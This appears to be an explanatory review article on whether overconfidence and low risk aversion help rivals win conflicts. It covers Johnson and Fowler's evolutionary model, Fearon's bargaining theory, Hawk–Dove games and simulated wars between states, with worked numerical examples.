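# Do overconfidence and low risk aversion win conflicts between rivals?

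## What do overconfidence, risk aversion and winning mean?

Overconfidence is the belief that one's ability or chance of success is higher than it is. Risk aversion is the preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same average value. An overconfident or less risk-averse rival will press claims and start fights that an accurate and cautious one would avoid, whether the rivals are animals at a carcass, firms in a market or states with a disputed border. Biologists, economists, psychologists and political scientists disagree about whether such a rival gains by this. In some formal models, overconfident competitors drive out accurate ones. But historians have blamed false optimism for ruinous wars, and experimenters report that overconfident people start fights and often do badly in them.

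Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers use the words. They use "overconfidence" for at least three different errors. Boldness can come from a mistaken belief or from a tolerance for risk. "Winning" is also ambiguous, because a state may win most of its wars and still end up poorer than a neighbour that fought none.

### Three errors under one name

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted empirical studies of overconfidence by what they measured. Overestimation means thinking that one has done, or will do, better than is the case, as when a student who got three answers right on a ten-question quiz believes he got five. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student thinks she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision means being too sure of an estimate. When researchers ask people to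 estimate a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

Roughly 64% of the studies looked at overestimation, 31% at overprecision and 5% at overplacement (a separate search for "better-than-average" found another 146 articles). Overplacement had the smallest share, but it matters most in conflict because relative strength decides a fight.

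Different kinds of overconfidence are not interchangeable. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their own performance but believe they did better than others. This happens because people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose everyone expects to score five on a quiz, but everyone scores two. A contestant senses that it went badly and lowers her estimate of her own score to three. She knows less about how the others did, so she lowers her estimate of their scores only to four. She has overestimated her own score by a point while placing herself below people who did equally badly. Sensible guesses from poor information can produce both errors, without any vanity or false modesty. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, the average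 participant put his chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on Amazonian vegetation at 6%. If war feels more like that quiz than like an easy task such as driving, a general could be too optimistic about how his own troops will perform and too pessimistic about whether they will win.

Overprecision can also make a ruler either too optimistic or too pessimistic about winning. If he rightly thinks his army is stronger but is too sure of it, he will overestimate his chance of victory. If he rightly thinks his army is weaker but is too sure of it, he will underestimate that chance and hold back from a fight worth risking.

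Psychologists use a broader term, positive illusions, for the common tendency to overrate one's qualities, control over events and safety from harm. *Illusion and Well-Being*, the classic paper by Taylor and Brown (1988), reviews experiments on all three. Most people think they drive better than others. People act as if they have more control over dice when they throw them themselves than when somebody else does. Students working on a group task rated themselves as friendlier and more assertive than observers rated them. Moderately depressed people and people with low self-esteem gave more balanced accounts. Taylor and Brown concluded that the illusions belong to normal mental health and promote contentment, care for others and productive work.

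Psychologists still dispute that last claim. Taylor and Brown defended it against two critics, Colvin and Block, in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994). Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) pooled the studies in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* and found that the tendency to rate oneself above average is robust, though stronger for personality traits than for abilities. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2019) combined 299 samples with 126,916 people in *Self-enhancement and psychological adjustment*. People with inflated views of themselves were better adjusted personally, but the results were mixed on how others saw them. The blog Replication Index objects that the evidence rests on self-ratings. The objection has force, since people who overrate their talents may well overrate their happiness too. Even if inflated self-views do make people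 happier, that doesn't show that such people are more likely to beat their rivals.

### A bad estimate or a tolerance for risk

Overconfidence concerns beliefs and risk aversion concerns preferences, and either can send a leader to war. Suppose that a leader disputes a territory worth 100 with a neighbour. If he attacks, his true chance of taking all of it is 40%, and otherwise he gets nothing. The neighbour offers him a share worth 30 to settle. (Leave the cost of fighting aside for the moment.)

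Economists often represent a cautious person by letting the value of a sum grow with its square root, so that each additional unit adds less value than the one before. For such a leader, the whole territory of 100 has a value of 10, and a 40% chance of winning it has a value of 4. Since 4 is the square root of 16, he would accept any sure offer above 16, so he accepts 30. If he wrongly believes his chance is 60%, the gamble has a value of 6, the same as a sure 36, so he refuses 30 and attacks. A leader who is indifferent to risk refuses 30 and attacks even when he knows his chance is 40%, because he values the gamble at its average of 40. The table gives the smallest offer that would keep each leader at peace.

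| | Believes 40% (correct) | Believes 60% (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 16 | 36 |
| Indifferent to risk | 40 | 60 |

To an onlooker, an overconfident, risk-averse leader and an accurate, risk-neutral one would look the same, since both refuse an offer of 30 and both win four times in ten. Better intelligence would persuade the first to accept the offer but would not change the second's decision. An accurate, risk-neutral leader never takes a gamble that is worse on average than the sure alternative. A leader does that only if he is wrong about the odds or likes risk. If the offer rises to 50, the only leader in the table who still attacks is the one who is both overconfident and risk-neutral, and he gets 10 less on average than he would by accepting.

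*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011), a study of simulated wars, makes the same distinction and adds a third term, aggression. It defines aggression as a willingness to attack whether or not one expects to win, and risk-taking as a willingness to attack despite recognising that the chance of winning is low. Overconfident states fit neither definition, because they attack only when they believe they will win.

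Other researchers use "aggression" for the conduct, whatever its motive. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) gave students imaginary international crises and scored their answers on a scale from concession through negotiation to military attack. The study measured confidence, the chance of success that a person perceives. A person is overconfident when that perceived chance is higher than the true one. Nobody knows the true chance in an invented crisis, so the experimenters could tell which students were more confident than others, but not which were overconfident. This difficulty runs through the whole literature. Historians of real wars can hardly do better, since each war happens only once.

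Resolve is the willingness to endure losses and hardship rather than yield. It does not require hope of victory, and defenders who expect to lose may fight to the end because surrender seems worse to them. A side can also be sure of its superiority but lack resolve, and go home after the first month of heavy losses.

### Four senses of winning

"Boldness wins" can mean that the bold side wins a fight once it starts, gets the prize, comes out ahead after costs, or survives many rounds. The same conduct can win in one sense and not in another. Suppose a state and its neighbours dispute ten prizes, each worth 100. The state would have an 80% chance of winning a fight over each of two prizes and a 40% chance over each of the other eight. Each fight costs it 30, won or lost. A cautious state fights only for the two prizes it is likely to win and gives up the rest, while a bold state fights for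 all ten.

The cautious state wins 80% of its fights and the bold one 48%. But the bold state wins 4.8 prizes on average against 1.6, and after costs it is ahead by 180 to 100. If the cost of a fight rises to 45, the cautious state is ahead by 70 to 30. The two are level at a cost of 40, where a fight with a 40% chance of victory breaks even. If one defeat in ten destroys the loser, the cautious state has a 96% chance of surviving all ten disputes and the bold one 59%.

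So a low rate of victory does not by itself show that boldness fails. The record of initiators, the sides that first use force, mostly shows who won the fight and leaves out prizes that were not fought over. A type can also spread even if its typical member fails. In the simulation by Johnson and colleagues, overconfident states are expected to lose more wars and many of them perish, yet most of the states left at the end are overconfident. Evolutionary models, including the one Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler used to study how overconfidence evolves, describe the spread of types, but a government choosing a policy presumably cares more about its own odds.

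### Why rivals fight at all

Nobody bargains in the ten disputes above, but in practice rivals usually can. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made this the starting point for much of the later theory. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can instead start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs to the two sides are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, as fractions of the prize, both prefer any share for A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to fighting. Because fighting is costly, a deal that both prefer usually exists, and the question is why they fail to reach it. Fearon's main answers are that each side has private information and a reason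 to misstate it, and that neither can bind itself to keep a bargain. He was less convinced by a third answer, that some prizes cannot be divided, and Powell (2006) argued that this is really a case of the second.

Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides would accept. Fearon notes that if both sides are risk-averse, such deals exist even when war costs nothing. He compares a leader who likes risk to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception.

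False optimism narrows the range of splits that both sides prefer to war. If each side is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. If each side puts its chance at 60%, each values war at $40, and both still prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to fighting. The range closes only when both reach 70%. Overconfidence rules out a bargain when the two sides overestimate their combined winnings by more than the combined costs of war, so the same overconfidence is more dangerous when war costs less.

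### Where the question came from

Historians linked overconfidence to war before theorists did. "Wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength," Geoffrey Blainey wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973), and he attributed the disagreement to moods with no basis in fact. Johnson and colleagues cite ten works, by Barbara Tuchman and Robert Jervis among others, that found overconfidence common on the eve of war and treated it as a cause. Johnson wrote or co-wrote two of the ten. On this view overconfidence is simply a defect, so it is odd that it persists despite the harm it does.

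In *Is military incompetence adaptive?*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham (1999) asks whether evolution could explain overconfidence in battle. He contrasts battles with raids. In a raid, one side picks its moment, appears to assess the other accurately, and suffers little. In a battle, both sides can assess each other, yet both often believe that they will win. He finds individual stupidity and the limits of human thinking unsatisfactory as explanations, so he proposes two ways in which this illusion might promote victory. Under the performance enhancement hypothesis, it suppresses negative thoughts and feelings, so people fight better. Under the opponent deception hypothesis, it makes a bluff more likely to succeed.

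The performance and deception explanations make different predictions. Better performance would help in any kind of fighting, while a bluff is useless in a surprise attack, because the victim has no chance to be intimidated. *Is Military Incompetence Adaptive?* (2002), a follow-up that reused Wrangham's title, drew on data about engagements mainly from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars. The results favoured deception over performance but did not rule out other explanations. The evidence, according to the subtitle, is "risk-taking behaviour", which does not necessarily show overconfidence. A weaker force that stands and fights may overestimate its chances, or it may know them and be cornered or under orders.

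The political scientist Dominic Johnson combined the work of historians and biologists. Johnson (2004), in *Overconfidence and War*, argued that states are no more rational than the people in them and that positive illusions help to explain why they fight. His doctoral thesis of the same year, *Who dares wins*, compares two wars with two crises. He finds that illusions drove leaders to violence against unreasonable odds in the First World War and Vietnam, but that something held the illusions in check in the Munich and Cuban missile crises. Four cases with known outcomes can illustrate a theory but hardly test it. According to an account of his work by Ethical Systems, he later put more weight on the advantages and described cognitive biases as "strategic instincts" that can give politicians an edge.

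### How boldness might pay

The proposals describe four ways boldness may help a rival. He may claim a prize that a cautious neighbour will not contest, and so gain it with little or no loss. He may try harder, because hope keeps him going after a more realistic man would have stopped. This is a broader version of Wrangham's performance hypothesis. He may intimidate rivals into giving way. And he may accept profitable gambles that a more cautious rival would turn down, as the risk-averse leader did when he settled for 30 although attacking was worth 40 on average.

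These routes depend on different qualities. Claiming and gambling require only a willingness to act, so low risk aversion works as well as a false belief, without the danger of taking gambles that lose on average. Both work best when the prize is large relative to the losses from fighting for it. Trying harder depends on belief, but belief could also undermine it, because someone certain of victory may see no need for effort. Intimidation depends on whether the rival can tell what one believes or prefers. Johnson and colleagues report the biologist Robert Trivers's argument that sincere self-deception has the advantage here, because a person who knows he is bluffing may give himself away.

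If boldness helps rivals win, they are under pressure to become bolder. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. Successful strategies can spread because their carriers survive, because others copy them, or because evolution has built them into human psychology, and all three appear in the simulation study. A government, firm or commander can also deliberately try to remove its own hesitation, meaning whatever holds it back, such as accurate doubt, risk aversion, fear or moral restraint. The fact that bold rivals do well on average is not enough to justify this, since they may be bold because they are strong. The rival that changes must do better than it would have done unchanged, and keep doing better once others follow. In Fearon's example, two states that could have divided $100 equally fight over it instead and end up with $30 each on average.

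## When does evolution favour overconfidence?

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) modelled the simplest way boldness might help, in which a bold rival takes prizes that a more cautious one leaves alone. They found that individuals who overrate their own strength displace those who judge it accurately in a population competing for resources, as long as the resources are worth enough compared with the losses from fighting over them. *Nature* published the work in 2011, and theorists have since extended the model and debated whether it is really about false beliefs.

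### How the model works

Two individuals come across a prize worth r, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one claims it, he takes it and loses nothing. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger takes the prize. If neither claims it, nobody gets it.

Each individual has a strength, h, and follows a simple rule, which is to claim the prize if he believes he is the stronger. He perceives his own strength as h + k, where k is his degree of confidence. An accurate individual has a k of zero, an overconfident one a positive k and an underconfident one a negative k. He also misjudges his rival's strength by a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. In the simplest version the error always has the same size, ε, so the rival looks either ε stronger or ε weaker than she is. Individual i therefore claims against rival j when

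h<sub>i</sub> + k<sub>i</sub> > h<sub>j</sub> + v<sub>i</sub>

where v<sub>i</sub> is his error about her, either +ε or −ε. Only relative strength matters here, so k is an error of overplacement, in Moore and Healy's terms.

If everyone judged strength perfectly, nobody would fight, because the stronger would claim and the weaker would leave. The random errors cause some fights and also leave some prizes unclaimed. An individual's average payoff, or fitness, is

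p<sub>W</sub>(r − c) + p<sub>L</sub>(−c) + p<sub>O</sub>r

where p<sub>W</sub> is his chance of winning a fight, p<sub>L</sub> his chance of losing one and p<sub>O</sub> his chance of taking the prize unopposed. Types with higher fitness spread. A population is stable if a newcomer with any other k would do worse in it than the residents do.

Suppose the error size is 1, on a scale where the gap in strength between two random individuals has a standard deviation of 1. One accurate individual (k = 0) joins a population in which everyone is overconfident (k = 1).

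The accurate individual first meets a rival who is weaker than he is by 0.5. He claims only when the error is in his favour, which is half the time. An overconfident resident in his place would believe himself 1.5 ahead and would always claim, since the error can take away only 1. The rival is overconfident too, and she claims half the time. Either man would get the prize by claiming it, because he is stronger than she is, but he would have to fight for it half the time, so a claim is worth r − c/2 on average. The resident always gets this and the accurate individual gets it half the time, so overconfidence gains r/2 − c/4 over accuracy.

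He then meets a rival who is stronger by 1.5, and he never claims. A resident in his place would believe himself only 0.5 behind and would claim whenever the error made the rival look weaker. The rival always claims, so the resident would have to fight and would lose. Overconfidence would lower his payoff by c/2 on average.

If these two meetings were equally common, overconfidence would pay when r/2 − c/4 is more than c/2, which means when r/c is more than 3/2. This is the threshold that Johnson and Fowler published. But the two meetings are not equally common if strengths follow a bell curve, because narrow gaps then occur more often than wide ones. An individual is ahead by up to 1 in about 34% of meetings and behind by between 1 and 2 in about 14%, and only in these ranges do the two types ever act differently. With these weights, overconfidence beats accuracy once r/c passes about 0.9.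 (The figure rises towards 3/2 as the errors get smaller.)

The published threshold of 3/2 comes from a different competitor, who underrates himself by 1. His choices differ from the residents' when he is ahead or behind by up to 2. The two cases are equally common, and the gains and losses are as just calculated, so the ratio has to reach 3/2 before overconfidence beats him. At lower ratios a timid individual does well among overconfident ones because he leaves the fights to them.

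### Which populations last

With errors of a fixed size, Johnson and Fowler found five stable populations.

| Benefit/cost ratio (r/c) | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone overconfident |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals; or everyone accurate, if errors are small enough |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone underconfident; or a mixture of accurate and very underconfident individuals, if errors are moderate |

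In the first row, everyone overrates himself by ε, the size of the error. A rival can look at most ε stronger than she is, so this bias is just enough to ensure that an individual never gives up a prize he would have won. Any further confidence only adds fights that he loses.

In the mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals, the overconfident share is (3r − c)/(r + 2c). When the value of the prize, r, equals the cost of a fight, c, two thirds are overconfident, one third underconfident and nobody is accurate. A population of accurate individuals can resist newcomers only if the error size is below about 1.34. Under Johnson and Fowler's conditions, with errors of size 1, it can do so only when r/c is between about 0.56 and 0.90.

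Because real errors vary in size, Johnson and Fowler also modelled errors that follow a bell curve. They could not solve this version with algebra, so they ran it on a computer for 10,000 combinations of prize, cost and error size. Only one type survives, and it is overconfident when the ratio of prize to cost (r/c) is above about 0.7 and underconfident when the ratio is below it. Accuracy is stable only at the threshold. Overconfidence can therefore take over even when a fight costs more than the prize is worth.

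A borderline case explains this surprising result. Suppose that, in a population of accurate individuals, one meets a rival who looks exactly as strong as he is. If he claims, she will claim too half the time, so claiming costs him c/2 on average. He gets the prize if she stays out or if he beats her, which happens between 5/8 and 3/4 of the time, depending on the size of the errors. The claim therefore breaks even when the ratio of the prize's value to the cost is between 0.67 and 0.8. Above the break-even ratio, accurate individuals lose out because they don't also claim against rivals who look slightly stronger.

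In Johnson and Fowler's variations on their model, the switch to overconfidence stayed at a ratio of about 0.7 with three competitors. It fell to about 0.6 when the winner's cost of fighting was 80% of the loser's, and to about 0.45 when it was 20%. More valuable prizes led to more fighting. Larger errors in assessing rivals strengthened the bias, whether the ratio favoured overconfidence or underconfidence.

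### Where the gain comes from

In this model, the overconfident gain only by taking prizes that stronger but hesitant rivals leave and by not backing away from rivals they would have beaten. Confidence never changes who wins a fight, because the stronger side always wins and the overconfident do not try harder or hold out longer. Rivals never see anyone's confidence, so it cannot intimidate them, though Johnson and Fowler regard any help it gives to bluffing as a possible extra. Two claimants also cannot divide the prize, whereas the states in Fearon's account of war usually could.

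The type that spreads can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a fight reduces each side's payoff by 50 and errors have size 1. The table shows the average payoff per meeting.

| | Among accurate rivals | Among overconfident rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate individual | 33 | 17 |
| Overconfident individual | 42 | 26 |

An individual gains about 9 by being overconfident, whatever the others are like. But when everyone is overconfident, each gets 26, compared with 33 in an accurate population. No prizes go unclaimed, compared with 17% in the accurate population, but the share of meetings that end in a fight rises from 17% to 48%. With errors of this size, a wholly overconfident population is better off than a wholly accurate one only if the prize is worth more than about 3.6 times the cost of a fight. When the prize is worth between 1.5 and 3.6 times that cost, selection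 favours overconfidence but leaves everyone worse off.

### Hawks and Doves

The Hawk–Dove game is a much older and simpler model of animal fighting than this one. A Hawk escalates until it wins or is seriously injured, while a Dove displays without fighting and retreats if attacked. If the prize's benefit outweighs the harm from injury, Hawks take over. If the harm is greater, the population settles into a mixture of Hawks and Doves. The game helped explain why animals with dangerous horns or teeth seldom kill each other.

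Johnson and Fowler show that the Hawk-Dove game is a special case of their model with only two levels of confidence. Hawks are infinitely overconfident and always claim the resource, while Doves are infinitely underconfident and never do. In their version both fighters bear the cost of a conflict, whereas in the usual game only the loser does. Hawks therefore take over when the value of the resource, r, is more than twice the cost to each fighter, c. Below that, the share of Hawks settles at 2r/(2c + r).

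A moderately overconfident individual can invade a population of Hawks, a population of Doves or a stable mixture of the two. In a population of Hawks, every meeting ends in a fight, so with the same prize of 100 and cost of 50, each Hawk gets nothing on average (half of 100, less 50). A newcomer with k = 1 wins as many prizes as a Hawk, because he always claims when he is stronger. But he stays out of about a quarter of the fights, all of which he would have lost, so he averages 13.

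In the model, selection favours enough confidence to make up for uncertainty about rivals, but individuals with much more than that do worse. The model also requires some ability to tell strong rivals from weak ones. Johnson and Fowler suggest that the Hawk–Dove game may predict the wrong outcome where animals have this ability, even in a biased form.

### A false belief or a lower threshold

The accurate individuals in this model do badly because their rule ignores the stakes, which has little to do with accuracy. They claim if they think they are stronger, whether the prize is worth ten times the cost of the fight or a tenth of it. A player who weighed the stakes would claim against some stronger-looking rivals when the prize was large and leave some weaker-looking ones alone when it was small. In the model, only bias can make individuals act this way.

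van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, raised this in a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*. The winning behaviour, they point out, could come about in two ways. Individuals could follow the simple rule and overrate their strength. Or they could see their strength correctly and be willing to fight opponents who seem slightly stronger. The algebra is the same either way, because overrating oneself by k and claiming against anyone who looks up to k stronger lead to identical choices. Van Veelen and Nowak left it to future studies to decide which describes people better.

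Johnson and Fowler accept that overconfidence and low risk aversion produce the same behaviour. They show that overconfident individuals act as if they had compared the average payoff of each claim with the premium they required for taking a risk. That premium depends on risk preference, so on this reading an accurate individual with enough tolerance for risk would do as well as an overconfident one. In the borderline case above, the claim has a positive average payoff, so he would only need to be indifferent to risk.

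In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) make a related distinction between cognitive biases, which affect beliefs, and outcome biases, which affect behaviour. They argue that outcome biases are suboptimal but cognitive biases can be optimal. Johnson and Fowler's overconfident individuals seem to have a cognitive bias, since they are wrong about themselves, but no outcome bias, since they act in their own interests. Marshall and colleagues say that explanations based on overestimating success in conflicts are "still lacking in crucial regards". Evidence is hard to collect because only the individual experiences a cognitive bias. They suggest that theorists study the mechanisms that produce behaviour and how the limits of those mechanisms evolved.

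Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) replied in the same issue with *The evolution of error*. They start from the example of smoke alarms, which makers set to be so sensitive that burnt toast triggers them, because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm. In the same way, if missing a prize is worse than losing a fight, it is better to err on the side of claiming. An individual could do this with accurate beliefs and a suitable policy for acting on them. But they argue that evolution may have produced a biased belief because it used fewer resources, was faster, or was easier to build from what the brain already had. A biased belief may also have been the best option available if evolving a better one required stages that reduced fitness. Brains also cannot keep track of all the odds and consequences that a correct calculation needs.

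These are good reasons to think that evolution could have favoured false beliefs, but they do not show that it did. They are much weaker for a government or a firm, which, unlike an individual with a fixed bias, can employ people to estimate the odds and can change its threshold when the stakes change. Johnson and Fowler suggest that people may have inherited a level of confidence that suited past conflicts but is harmful in modern ones, perhaps including war, because the losses from fighting are now larger relative to the possible gains.

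A false belief has a clearer advantage for someone who is too averse to risk and can't change that. Gannon and Zhang (2020), in *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, cite earlier work by Zhang showing that the best belief for a risk-averse decision-maker is an optimistic one. If the risk-averse leader in the territorial dispute believed that his chance of winning was 63% instead of 40%, he would hold out for 40 rather than 16, as a risk-neutral leader with an accurate belief would. His optimism would offset his risk aversion only as long as neither changed.

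The evidence on people doesn't settle which account is right. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that this line of explanation, known as error management theory, is hard to match with the existing data on optimism, and that some of the evidence contradicts it. Moore and Healy's findings also fit Johnson and Fowler's model awkwardly. Johnson and Fowler expect bias to be most extreme in unfamiliar situations, such as those involving international relations, new technologies or untested leaders, and to take the form of overconfidence when the prize is large enough. But the students who faced the quiz on Amazonian vegetation knew little about the subject or their opponents, presumably had little to lose, and still expected to be beaten.

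Van Veelen and Nowak also describe how overconfidence can spread even if it loses on average. People who think they are good at roulette will lose money overall, but the biggest winners will come from among them, since the others hardly play. Suppose 1,000 people each stake 100 on red at a table with one zero. They end up with about 97 on average, less than the 100 they started with, but about 486 of them have 200. If only the richest few leave descendants or attract imitators, those few will all be gamblers. Such strong selection would favour people who knew the odds and enjoyed the game just as much as people who were wrong about the odds.

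### When rivals can see confidence

In Johnson and Fowler's model, a stronger rival may stay out because she misjudges the other's strength, but never because she knows he is overconfident. Gannon and Zhang study what happens when a rival does know. To isolate this effect, they give all players the same strength, so each has an even chance in any fight, and let them differ only in what they believe their chance to be. A fight costs each side more than half the prize's value but less than all of it. A player who judged his chance accurately would therefore stay out if he knew his opponent would fight, but a player certain of winning would fight anyway.

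Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a fight costs each side 60. Anyone who puts his chance of winning above 60% will fight whatever the other does. An accurate opponent who can see this backs down, and the overconfident player takes the prize without a fight. Overconfident players spread until they meet each other too often, since a fight between two of them leaves each with −10 on average. In this example they settle at between 83% and 91% of the population, depending on how the less confident players deal with one another. Within the range of costs that Gannon and Zhang assume, their share is always more than half. Overconfidence makes a player willing to fight even when he should expect a net loss, which accurate beliefs and a taste for profitable gambles would not do. Because others know this, he seldom has to fight.

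Gannon and Zhang then suppose that confidence is hidden. They conclude that at least two thirds of players will be overconfident, provided that no sizeable group is exactly accurate. The result depends heavily on that proviso, because the equilibrium fixes only how often players fight, which is 91% of the time in this example. A population of accurate players who fought at random 91% of the time would also satisfy it, and Gannon and Zhang note that accurate and overconfident players do equally well in this case. A hidden false belief therefore gives a player no advantage over an accurate player who fights as often as the equilibrium requires.

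They also describe a case in which overconfidence dies out. If a player's payoff falls with the square of his misjudgement of himself, so that large errors reduce it far more than small ones, only accurate players survive. Economists whose work Gannon and Zhang review have reached a similar result for complete financial markets, where traders can insure against or bet on every outcome. Traders with correct beliefs come to dominate these markets in the long run, but mistaken traders may survive when markets are incomplete.

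### When rivals can bluff

Overconfident individuals may also face rivals who bluff. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, simulated players who both overrate themselves and exaggerate to others. Each player has a fixed real ability. His overconfidence is the amount he adds to it in his own estimate, and his bluffing is the amount he adds when he displays it to neighbours. He claims the prize if his own estimate exceeds the ability his neighbour displays. Payoffs follow the same pattern as in Johnson and Fowler's model, but players meet only their neighbours in a network and copy the traits of those who do better.

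Left to themselves, the players became highly overconfident and bluffed heavily. Those who bluffed little disappeared first, and once everyone was bluffing, the more overconfident players did better. This is because if everyone exaggerates and a player believes them, he will never claim anything unless he also overestimates himself.

Li and colleagues then added a penalty. A bluffer exposed in a fight could lose his reputation, and his overconfidence and bluffing would then fall to the lowest levels in the population. They also varied how readily players claimed prizes, which changed how often fights revealed the truth. More fights and more punishment reduced both traits, though overconfidence fell more easily and bluffing always ended up higher. The punishment fell mainly on players with low ability. Stronger players became more overconfident and bluffed more than the rest, because they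 could often take prizes unopposed and usually won the fights they had.

Johnson and Fowler's thresholds did not hold in Li and colleagues' simulation, where the ratio of prize to cost hardly affected overconfidence, whether punishment was rare or frequent. When every exposed bluffer was punished and players were very ready to claim the prize, overconfidence almost vanished at every ratio tested.

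## Why do overconfident states take over in simulated wars?

In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfident individuals gained partly by taking prizes that nobody defended. A state can rarely take its neighbour's land this way, because the neighbour will fight for it. In Johnson and colleagues' simulated wars, every attack leads to fighting and bluffing never works. Overconfident states still take over, though most of them perish along the way.

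### How the simulation works

The simulated world is a grid of 30 by 30 provinces, which 50 states share at the start. Each state begins with about 18 provinces on average, one of which holds its capital. When a state judges its chances, it multiplies its resources by its own confidence factor, α. A state with an α of 1 is unbiased, one with an α of 2 thinks it has twice the resources it really has, and one with an α of 0.5 thinks it has half.

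Each state misjudges only its own strength and sees its neighbours' strength correctly. Johnson and colleagues justify this with psychological evidence that people overrate themselves but judge third parties without bias. They also wanted to avoid building their result into the model, since rivals who shared an overconfident state's view of its own strength would back down.

The computer draws each state's α at random, so that half the states start out overconfident and half underconfident. About one in twelve overrates itself fourfold or more. The simulation then repeats five phases:

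1. Each state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces and adds it to its stock, which starts at 10 units per province.
2. Each state estimates its chance of beating each neighbour and attacks the one it is most likely to beat, provided that the chance exceeds a threshold, w. The usual value of w is 0.5.
3. A state with several wars on its hands divides its resources among them in proportion to the size of the states it faces.
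4. Each war ends in victory for one side. The odds depend on the two sides' real resources in that war, and equal resources give even odds.
5. The winner takes one neighbouring province from the loser. If the loser's capital falls, or if provinces lose their connection to it, the leftover provinces become independent states with the same α as the old one.

Suppose a state with 10 units and an α of 2 borders a state with 15. It believes it is ahead 20 to 15, so it attacks. In fact it has 10 of the 25 units in the war, or 40%, so it will probably lose. An unbiased state in its place would not have attacked.

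Overconfidence never changes which neighbour a state prefers to attack, since the weakest always looks the easiest to beat. It only adds wars against opponents who are actually stronger. Johnson and colleagues therefore initially hypothesised that overconfident states would die out.

### What happened

Johnson and colleagues ran the simulation 200 times, stopping each run when only one state remained or no states had fought for 50 steps. Most runs ended with a single state. The median α of the surviving states rose well above 1, and settled at around 4 in the one run they show in detail. States with extremely high or extremely low α did badly.

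To check that this didn't depend on their settings, they varied the size of the grid, whether it had edges, the number of states, how strongly superior resources determined who won a war, and how much α varied at the start. They ran each of the 162 combinations 50 times. The median α at the end was above 1 in every combination, ranging from 1.05 to 3.09 with an average of 1.6. A median of 1.05 could easily arise by chance in 50 runs, but if overconfidence had given no advantage, about half the combinations should have ended below 1.

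### Why overconfident states did better

Johnson and colleagues call their first explanation the lottery effect. Overconfident states lose more wars, but they also enter more, which is like buying more lottery tickets. Many overreach and disappear, but a few win several wars in a row and grow. Their extra provinces bring resources that make the next victory more likely. Unbiased and underconfident states mostly fight when a stronger neighbour attacks them, and they gradually lose land.

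The second explanation is that overconfident states gang up on a victim without meaning to. Suppose a state with 24 units lies between two states with 15 each, and is the weakest neighbour of both. If both are unbiased, neither attacks, because each expects to fight 15 against 24. If both have an α of 2, each believes it has 30 units, and both attack. The victim has to send 12 units to each front, so each attacker has 15 of the 27 units in its war and will probably win.

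The unbiased states in this example also misjudged the odds. A state in the simulation can't foresee whether a third party will join in, so it compares its whole strength with its neighbour's. An unbiased state is therefore too pessimistic when another state is about to attack the same target, and too optimistic when it is about to be attacked itself.

The third explanation is that overconfidence can offset an overly cautious attack threshold. Suppose states attack only if they believe they have at least 60% of the combined resources, a lead of 3 to 2. An unbiased state with 13 units would then not attack a neighbour with 10, though it would probably win. A state with an α of 1.5 would attack every weaker neighbour and no others, because its overconfidence exactly cancels the excess caution in the rule.

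Underconfidence helps when states will attack with only 40% of the resources, because unbiased states then start wars they will probably lose, while a state that underrates itself by a third avoids them. Johnson and colleagues say that underconfident states come out ahead when w, the threshold for attacking, is below 0.5, which would make for an unusually peaceful world. When w is above 0.5, overconfidence does even better than in the main runs. The researchers think a high threshold is more realistic because real states are usually reluctant to attack without a clear advantage.

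### Could an accurate state do the same?

Van Veelen and Nowak's objection applies here too, since an unbiased state with a suitably lower threshold w would fight the same wars as an overconfident one. Johnson and colleagues reply that overconfidence is a better way to produce attacks than aggression or risk-taking, because pure aggression ignores the odds and weighing risks properly takes a lot of accurate information. But an unbiased state with a lower w would need no more information than the overconfident states in their simulation use.

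Simulations of animal conflict raise the same difficulty. In *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions*, selection favoured individuals that overestimated the value of the food they were competing for. The researchers acknowledge that overestimating may have helped only by making the animals more likely to fight.

The unbiased states are also short-sighted, since they consider one war at a time. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, studied rulers who know the true odds and plan ahead. The winner of each war takes over the loser's whole kingdom and can go on to attack the next. A ruler with resources x beats one with resources y with probability

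x<sup>γ</sup> / (x<sup>γ</sup> + y<sup>γ</sup>)

where γ measures how strongly resources decide wars. If γ is above 1, the richer side gains on average from fighting. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that with three or more kingdoms, every ruler then attacks for as long as he has an opponent, until one ruler owns everything.

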